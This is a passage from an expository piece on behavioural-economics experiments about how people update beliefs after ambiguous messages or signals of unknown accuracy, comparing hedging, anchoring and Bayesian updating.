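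Someone who thinks both colours of ball equally likely guesses 75 after a cross or a hash. A maxmin agent that updates every prior guesses higher if the cutoff is above 75. With a cutoff of 90, for example, a guess of 75 is off by 20 on average if the number is in the upper range and by about 11 if it is in the lower one. A guess of 81.6 hedges completely, because it is off by about 13.4 on average in both ranges.

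Kellner and colleagues focused on people who had updated correctly when the odds were known. Ambiguous messages moved these people's guesses in the predicted direction. Among those who were ambiguity-averse, hedging explained a significant part of the shift. Anchoring, the tendency to guess closer to an irrelevant number, explained about as much. Ambiguity-neutral people did not seem to hedge.

So people do respond to ambiguity when it comes with information they want. Kellner and colleagues suggest that people may ignore only the messages that have no value in advance. Ambiguity-averse participants could still have done better, judged in advance by their own standards, if they had treated the cross and the hash as the same message, "50 or more", and guessed 75.

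### Signals of unknown strength

A source can also be truthful but of unknown accuracy. Epstein and Schneider's investors treat bad news from such a source as more reliable than good news. Epstein and Halevy (2023), in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, tested a similar case on 154 people in Toronto and analysed the answers of 129. An urn was equally likely to hold nine red balls and one black or nine black and one red. Each person chose a colour to bet on and stated what known chance of winning the same prize would be as good as the bet.

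They then saw a ball from a second urn, which held the same ten balls plus equal numbers of extra red and black ones. One group knew there were five extra balls of each colour, while the other knew only that there were either none or 45 of each. For the second group, a ball of the chosen colour raises the probability of winning from 0.50 to 0.82 if there are no extra balls, but only to 0.53 if there are 45 of each. A ball of the other colour lowers it to 0.18 or 0.47, respectively. A maxmin agent that updates every prior therefore uses 0.53 after good news and 0.18 after bad.

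In the group that knew the number of extra balls, 50% of people gave values after the two signals that averaged to about their starting value, as a Bayesian's must. In the other group, 32% did. The other group had more people whose average fell below their starting value, as the cautious investor's does (32%, compared with 20%), and more whose average was above it (36%, compared with 30%).

But people did not treat bad news as especially reliable. In the group with the unknown number of balls, 64 of 69 lowered their valuation after bad news by less than a Bayesian would who thought both numbers equally likely. About three quarters also raised it after good news by less than that Bayesian would. Epstein and Halevy note that both patterns would make sense if people thought the weaker signal was more likely.

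Yucheng Liang's study of unknown information sources found a different asymmetry. Liang asked people how much money various bets were worth to them after signals of known and unknown accuracy. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, people reacted too little to signals of unknown accuracy, and this underreaction was stronger when the news was good. This is closer to how Epstein and Schneider's investors behave. The two studies used different bets and measured values differently, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

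### What counts as evidence for a rule

None of these experiments had a source that wanted to mislead. In Shishkin and Ortoleva's experiment, a chip drawn from a bag determined whether a message was true or false. Kellner and colleagues used a computer as the sender so that moral feelings about another person would not affect the guesses, but this also left participants no reason to consider the sender's motives. The results show how people handle an unknown reporting rule when nobody gains from their mistakes. People might be more suspicious of a sender whose pay depended on fooling them, or they might trust a human sender more than a random draw.

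Even an experiment with a paid deceiver could establish only how people update. That would help predict whether a manipulator will succeed, and it could rule out models such as Beauchêne and colleagues' as descriptions of most people. A simulation is more useful for choosing how to update, because it shows which rule earns more in a given environment, but the agent still has to judge whether its own environment is similar. For example, Stan's flat prior works well for a player who sees every toss but badly for one who hears about the tosses from the ticket seller.

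The popularity of full Bayesian updating in Mannheim is a poor argument for adopting it. Half of Epstein and Halevy's first group departed from Bayes' rule even though they knew all the odds, and hardly anyone would give up the rule in such a case because of that.
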